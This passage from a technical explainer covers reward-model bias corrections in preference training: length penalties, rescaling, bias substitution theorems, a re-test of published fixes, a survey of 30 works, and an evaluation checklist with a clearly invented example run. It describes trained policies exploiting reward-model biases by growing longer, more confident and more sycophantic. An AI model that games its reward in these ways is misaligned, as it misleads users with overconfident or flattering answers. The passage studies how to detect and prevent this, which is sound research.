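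### A penalty that grows with the reward

The best counter-evidence comes from a different way of applying the penalty. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, multiply the reward by a factor that depends on length instead of subtracting a price per token. For an answer of length $\ell$ in a group with average length $\bar\ell$, the new reward is

$$\hat R = \frac{R}{1 + \alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell}$$

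where $R$ lies between 0 and 1. To see the difference, take a bad answer of 100 tokens with a reward of 0.1 and a good answer of 300 tokens with a reward of 0.9. Subtracting 0.005 per token gives −0.4 and −0.6, so the bad answer wins because it is short. With $\alpha$ at 0.33, the formula gives 0.09 and 0.60. A worthless answer gains nothing from brevity, because any multiple of zero is zero. Dividing by the group's average also means that prompts which need long answers don't incur a larger penalty.

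Li and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on chat prompts, using the Skywork reward model from the overconfidence experiment. They scored the trained models on Arena-Hard without adjusting for length and on AlpacaEval with a length adjustment.

| Model | Training | Arena-Hard | Tokens | AlpacaEval | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Qwen3-4B | Plain GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
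| Qwen3-4B | With rescaling | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Qwen3-8B | Plain GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| Qwen3-8B | With rescaling | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

Plain GRPO doubled the length of the larger model's Arena-Hard answers. With rescaling, the score rose from 77.2 to 92.8 while the average length grew by only 7 tokens. A length correction therefore need not reduce measured quality, even when the reward model is known to have other biases. In a direct comparison, subtracting a penalty lowered the task reward at every strength Li and colleagues tried.

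#### Why such a small penalty works

In the chat runs, $\alpha$ was 0.00133, about 250 times smaller than in the example above. At this value, the factor for an answer 20% longer than average is just 0.0005 lower than the factor for an answer 20% shorter than average. Early in training, when two answers might have rewards of 0.4 and 0.6, that difference is negligible.

The length penalty matters later because Li and colleagues computed $R$ by subtracting the raw score of a fixed reference answer and then applying the function $\sigma$, which flattens out near 1. Two answers that beat the reference by 9 and 10 points have values of $R$ that differ by less than 0.0001, so the shorter one now gets the higher reward even if its raw score is a point lower. GRPO then divides by the spread within the group, so even these tiny differences produce full-sized updates. This probably explains why answers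 in the chat runs first grew longer and then shrank. The result therefore depends on the flattening and the choice of $\alpha$ as well as on multiplying instead of subtracting.

#### What the chat runs did not measure

Li and colleagues do not report stated confidence for any of their models. They measured accuracy in separate runs on mathematics and code, where rescaling also helped. On the 2025 problems of AIME, a mathematics competition, a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 39.4% to 46.9% and used 39% fewer tokens. But the reward in those runs came from checking the answer, so the model could not raise it by sounding sure. Li and colleagues report no results on factual questions for the chat models, whose reward did favour confidence.

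The chat scores can't rule out a shift in the policy's confidence. Both benchmarks use a language model as judge, and it may score confident answers above hedged ones for the same reasons the reward model does. Rescaling also leaves the reward model's bias against hedging in place. In the two-feature example, a correction that held length constant still moved confidence by 0.42.

The two studies also differ in the size of the policy, the cap on answer length (4,096 tokens compared with 256) and the form of the penalty. Any of these might explain why one study found harm where the other didn't look. A small experiment could settle the question by giving the original Qwen3-8B, the plain GRPO version and the rescaled version the same 1,000 TriviaQA questions and asking for a probability with each answer. The standard error of a difference in accuracy would be about 2 points, small enough to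 detect a loss like the 15-point drop in the overconfidence experiment.

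## Checking a model trained with several fixes

Developers usually test a reward correction on a fixed set of answers collected before training. They might confirm that the corrected reward no longer rises with length and still picks the better answer in most pairs. But training then moves the model toward answers with a high reward, and these can be very different from the ones in the test set.

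In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with DPO on pairs in which the chosen answer had three sections with bold headings and the rejected answer had two. The model averaged 5.9 sections per answer before training and 81.1 afterwards, when it made nearly every word a separate heading. When both answers in each pair had three sections, the average barely changed, to 6.1. A reward that is accurate on every answer with two or three sections could still be badly wrong on answers with 81.

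### Five outcomes

*Reward Bias Substitution* classifies a fix by comparing the best policy under the original reward with the best policy under the corrected reward, using the same reference model and beta for both. The classification depends on whether true quality changed and whether any bias other than the targeted one changed. A feature counts as a bias if it makes no difference to average true quality once the prompt and the other features are fixed.

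| True quality | No other bias changes | Another bias changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Bias substitution (neutral) |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Bias substitution (harmful) |

The model that became shorter, more confident and less accurate under a length penalty belongs in the bottom right cell.

These categories leave out the targeted bias, so a length penalty that shortens answers without changing their quality has "no effect", unless the measure of quality includes brevity. Any change in another bias counts as a "side effect", even a decrease. Most people would welcome a length penalty that also made a model less sycophantic, so it helps to record the direction of each change.

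The outcome can also depend on the data used to fit the fix. In one example from the paper, annotators' liking for length grows more than proportionally as answers get longer, so the estimated slope of reward against length differs between test sets. When the test answers are of average length, the slope is 1.0, and subtracting it leads to harmful substitution. When they are 1.5 standard deviations shorter, the slope is −1.4, so subtracting it adds a reward for length, and the outcome is success with a side effect. The learned reward, the reference model and beta are the same in both cases.

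### Why a fixed test set cannot tell them apart

By the paper's first theorem, a single learned reward with a single fix can lead to success, success with a side effect, bias substitution or overcorrection, depending only on the reference model. The test set, true quality and beta are the same in all four cases, so every score computed from the test set is also the same, even one that compares the learned reward with true quality directly.

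The proof reuses the normal distributions from the earlier example with length and confidence, and adds true quality as a third feature. The learned reward is the sum of the three features, and the fix removes length from it. With a beta of 1, removing length changes the policy's average confidence by minus the correlation between length and confidence in the reference model's answers, and its average quality by minus the correlation between length and quality.

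| Length and confidence | Length and quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

(The first two columns give correlations in the reference model's answers. The published proof uses +0.5 in the second and third rows of the first column, so confidence falls there, but the outcomes are the same.)

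None of these correlations appears in the test set, where the three features are independent. The theorem assumes that rewards and features are bounded, that no feature in the test set is a combination of the others, and that each feature can vary while the others stay fixed. Normal distributions are unbounded, so the proof truncates them at a large finite value, which doesn't change the outcomes.

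The theorem shows that such cases exist, but it assumes that the test answers don't come from the reference model. If they do and beta is known, one can estimate what the trained policy would do by weighting each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its reward. This becomes impractical as drift grows, because the number of answers needed is roughly the exponential of the KL divergence, or about 22,000 per prompt at 10 nats.

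Test-set scores are still informative. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an experiment in which Wen and colleagues (2025) trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise and optimised policies against each one. The rank correlation between RewardBench accuracy and policy quality was 0.75 under best-of-n sampling and 0.61 under PPO, with the other reward models used as a proxy for true quality. Correlations of this size are high enough to discard a poor reward model but not to choose between two that score about the same.

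#### Reward scale

Accuracy also doesn't detect changes in the size of rewards, because it depends only on their order. Removing several directions at once can make rewards smaller, which acts like raising beta, but a fix can also make rewards larger. In one of the paper's examples, removing the length term raises the variance of the reward from 1.25 to 2.00, because length had partly cancelled the other terms. The standard deviation grows by 26%, which has the same effect on the policy as lowering beta by 21%.

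### What the policies' own answers can show

According to the second theorem, it is enough to measure average true quality and the average level of every other bias on answers from both policies to identify the outcome. The proof is short because these averages define the outcome categories. The change in quality gives the row of the table, and the changes in the other biases give the column.

The theorem requires finite averages, a known measure of true quality and a list of the features that count as biases. It applies however the fix worked, so it also covers R-DPO, SimPO and filtered data. For DPO, the paper proves the first theorem only for corrections applied directly to a trained policy's implicit reward, and only for scores that don't change when the same constant is added to the reward of every answer to a prompt. The paper only conjectures that the same limit holds for changes to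 the loss, such as R-DPO.

The second theorem's conditions are hard to meet in practice because true quality can only be estimated. In the length-penalty experiment, a team that relied on multiple-choice accuracy would have missed the harm. A judge model can also miss harm if it has the same biases as the reward model.

The list of biases to measure is never complete, so a policy can develop a flaw that the measurements don't show. Averages can also hide changes that cancel out, for example if a policy becomes more confident on half its answers and less confident on the rest.

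Averages from finite samples always vary a little, so the paper treats a change as zero if it is within the margin of error. Checking five independent biases at the 95% level then gives a 23% chance of at least one false alarm. Missing a real side effect is the more worrying error because it happens easily with small samples, which have wide margins of error. It is better to decide in advance how large a change would matter and then collect enough answers to detect it.

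### A re-test of two length fixes

*Reward Bias Substitution* tested two published length corrections on the five reward models from *One Bias After Another*. The first, also from *One Bias After Another*, removes a length direction inside the reward model. The second, post-hoc calibration (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), fits a smooth curve of reward against length across all answers and subtracts it.

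A small Llama model wrote 64 answers to each prompt. The researchers fitted both corrections on one set of prompts and used the reward models to pick the best answers to another. On AlpacaEval prompts, calibration reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Both figures pool answers to different prompts, but selection only compares answers to the same prompt. The next table shows the correlations within prompts, before and after calibration.

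| Reward model | AlpacaEval, before | AlpacaEval, after | School mathematics, before | School mathematics, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.297 | 0.015 |
| Allen AI, Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 0.030 | 0.146 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.022 | 0.112 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | −0.005 | 0.134 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | −0.024 | 0.074 |

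On AlpacaEval, the correlation changed sign for all three Skywork models and became more negative for Allen AI's model. On mathematics, the correlation ended up positive for every model and larger than before for the four newer ones. Only the old DeBERTa model improved on both.

For example, suppose a reward model gives both answers to an easy prompt a score of 1, and both answers to another prompt a score of 3. The first two answers have 100 and 200 tokens, and the other two have 300 and 400. The model has no length bias within either prompt, but a line fitted through all four points has a slope of 0.008 per token. Subtracting that line removes the pooled correlation, but the longer answer to each prompt now scores 0.8 less than the shorter one. The correction has removed a difference between prompts, which never affected training, and created a length penalty within them. On mathematics,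 the correction may have had the opposite effect, because harder problems have longer solutions and lower scores.

Removing the length direction did better by this measure. On AlpacaEval, it moved the within-prompt correlation towards zero for all five reward models, probably because the direction was estimated from long and short answers to the same question. However, it made the Allen AI model's selections worse even though it moved that model's correlation from −0.061 to −0.011, so the within-prompt correlation can't replace a measure of quality.

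The effects of calibration on the selected answers were mixed and mostly small. Length-controlled win rates against the uncalibrated reward models ranged from 48.2% to 51.2%, with two of the five significantly below 50%. Accuracy on mathematics fell by 3.6 points for Allen AI's model, or about 29 of the 807 problems, and by no more than 0.6 points for the others. Some of the changes in win rate may come from length itself. Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that one model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% when only the answer length requested in the instructions changed.

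The re-test also used one untuned calibration strength. In the original experiments, DPO on calibrated rewards raised length-controlled win rates by about 7 to 9.5 points over DPO on uncalibrated ones. The re-test is therefore good evidence that a pooled correlation can mislead, but much weaker evidence that calibration is a poor method. Picking the best of 64 answers corresponds to at most 3.2 nats of KL divergence, far less than many training runs reach. The researchers also did not measure confidence or sycophancy in the selected answers, so the two significant losses could be overcorrection or bias substitution.

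### Thirty published fixes

The same paper surveys 30 works on reducing biases in preference learning and finds none with enough evidence to establish success in its sense.

| Evidence | Works |
|---|---|
| True quality fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| Quality rose on the policy's answers, but other biases went largely unmeasured | 12 |
| No usable comparison of quality with and without the fix | 13 |

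The evidence against two of the first five comes from the re-test. Another of the five is Park and colleagues' work on R-DPO, where both strengths of the length penalty lowered the win rate on Reddit summaries from about 56% to about 45% at a beta of 0.05. Park and colleagues called the change statistically insignificant, but the survey estimates that it is significant. Each setting had only one training run, so neither assessment accounts for variation between seeds.

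The correlation between reward and length is a poor target on its own, because a reward model that has learned almost nothing will also show little length bias. When Singhal and colleagues balanced answer lengths in the WebGPT data, the correlation went from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Some of the twelve works in which quality rose also measured one or two other features. For example, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) raised a length-controlled win rate from 52.4% to 59.9% and tracked answer length and refusals of harmless requests. Refusals rose by 0.1 to 0.7 points in a separate best-of-n test. None of the 30 works measured confidence in the trained policies' answers.

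The lack of evidence for success doesn't show that the twelve works failed. Most probably improved their models, and a practitioner may well accept a side effect in exchange for better answers. The survey's standard is also demanding, since the works had no agreed list of biases to measure.

### Correcting several biases at once

An appendix to *Reward Bias Substitution* discusses correcting more than one bias. If a single regression estimates how the reward depends on all the biases, subtracting the estimated effects one at a time gives the same result as subtracting them together. This no longer holds if the corrections are non-linear or of different kinds, or if the developer estimates the second correction after applying the first.

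The earlier two-feature example shows how much the order can matter. The reward had a weight of 1 on length and 0.5 on confidence, and the two features had a correlation of −0.4. Suppose a developer regresses the reward on length alone and subtracts the result, then does the same for confidence. The first slope is 0.8 instead of 1 because longer answers tend to be less confident. The table shows what remains in the reward and how far the policy then moves at a beta of 1.

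| Correction | Weight left on length | Weight left on confidence | Shift in length | Shift in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length first | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Confidence first | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Both in one regression | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bias corrected last disappears from the policy, while the other partly remains. Whichever order the corrections are made in, a developer who checks only the latest one would find that it worked and miss what remains of the other bias.

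*One Bias After Another* avoids this problem when it removes several directions inside a reward model. It first makes the directions perpendicular to each other (the Gram-Schmidt procedure) and then removes them together. The order of the directions doesn't change what the procedure removes, provided the developer estimated all of them on the original reward model.

When the biases carry real information, joint correction can remove some of the reward for useful detail along with the reward for length. According to the appendix, even if a reward has no measurable dependence on any of the listed biases, a policy trained on it can still shift along all of them, because the correction was fitted to the test set. Even measurements on the policy's own answers can show only that the policy did not substitute one listed bias for another.

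### A checklist

The comparison that matters is between the full recipe and the same recipe without the fix in question, because a fix can behave differently alone. For each such comparison:

1. Before training, write down the measures of quality, the other biases to track and the size of change that would matter for each.
2. Train at least two reference models from different model families, with and without the fix. The first theorem shows that the same reward can help one and harm another.
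3. Report the standard deviation of the reward among answers to the same prompt, before and after the fix. Pooling prompts would include differences between them that don't affect the policy.
4. Compare the policies at equal KL divergence from the reference model as well as at equal beta. The categories assume equal beta, but a change in reward scale can make that comparison misleading.
5. Measure length, stated confidence, sycophancy and accuracy on the policies' own answers to new prompts. Refusals and formatting are cheap to add.
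6. Test the judge with padded copies of answers, to rule out a length bias like that of the judge in *BA-DPO*, and choose one that isn't closely related to the reward model.
7. If quality falls, repeat the run with the fix at partial strength.

The last step distinguishes two causes of overcorrection. If a weaker version of the fix works better than no fix, the original was too strong. If the fix doesn't help at any strength, the targeted feature probably carried information about quality that the fix removed.

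### The checklist on an invented run

Suppose a team trains five reward models with label smoothing, uses the lowest of their scores as the reward, and wants to know whether to add a length penalty. The team counts quality as having fallen if either win rate or factual accuracy falls by more than the margin of error, and as having risen if at least one rises and neither falls.

On the fixed test set, the penalty cuts the within-prompt correlation between reward and length from 0.30 to 0.02 and leaves ranking accuracy at 71%. It also reduces the reward's standard deviation within prompts from 2.0 to 1.6, so policies trained with the penalty drift less at the original beta of 0.05. The team therefore also trains them with a beta of 0.04, which brings the KL divergence back to about its level without the penalty. The table gives the results at equal drift for two reference models, A and B, averaged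 over four seeds. All the numbers are invented.

| Measure | A, no penalty | A, penalty | B, no penalty | B, penalty | Margin of error for a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence (nats) | 40 | 39 | 41 | 41 | – |
| Tokens per answer | 310 | 250 | 295 | 238 | ±8 |
| Win rate against the reference model | 58% | 61% | 57% | 58% | ±2.5 |
| Accuracy on factual questions | 55% | 54% | 52% | 47% | ±3 |
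| Stated confidence | 78% | 82% | 76% | 82% | ±2 |
| Right answers dropped when a user objects | 40% | 41% | 42% | 43% | ±4 |
| Refusals | 2% | 2% | 3% | 3% | ±1 |

With model A, the win rate rises by 3 points and accuracy stays within its margin, but confidence rises by 4 points, so the result is a success with a side effect. With model B, accuracy falls by 5 points and confidence rises by 6, which is harmful bias substitution. No one could have predicted this difference from the test-set results, because both policies were trained on the same reward.

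The team also tests the judge for length bias on 400 pairs, each containing an original answer and a padded copy. The judge picks the padded copy 57% of the time, with a standard error of 2.5 points, so it favours longer answers. This bias can't explain the higher win rate with model A, because that model's answers became shorter. It might hide a gain with model B, but that model's loss of factual accuracy doesn't depend on this judge.

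The team rejects the penalty at this strength and tries half of it, again at equal drift:

| Measure | Change with A | Change with B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per answer | −34 | −33 |
| Win rate | +2 points | +1 point |
| Accuracy on factual questions | 0 points | −1 point |
| Stated confidence | +1 point | +1 point |

Sycophancy and refusals don't change. The answers are now more than 30 tokens shorter, but every other change is within its margin, so both outcomes count as "no effect". If shorter answers are worth having for their own sake, the half-strength penalty is the better choice.

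The margins still allow a loss of up to 4 points of accuracy with model B. If the team had decided beforehand that a loss of 3 points would matter, it would need more questions, and probably more seeds, before adopting the penalty for that model. The team should use fresh prompts, because it chose the half-strength penalty after seeing the results on the first set.
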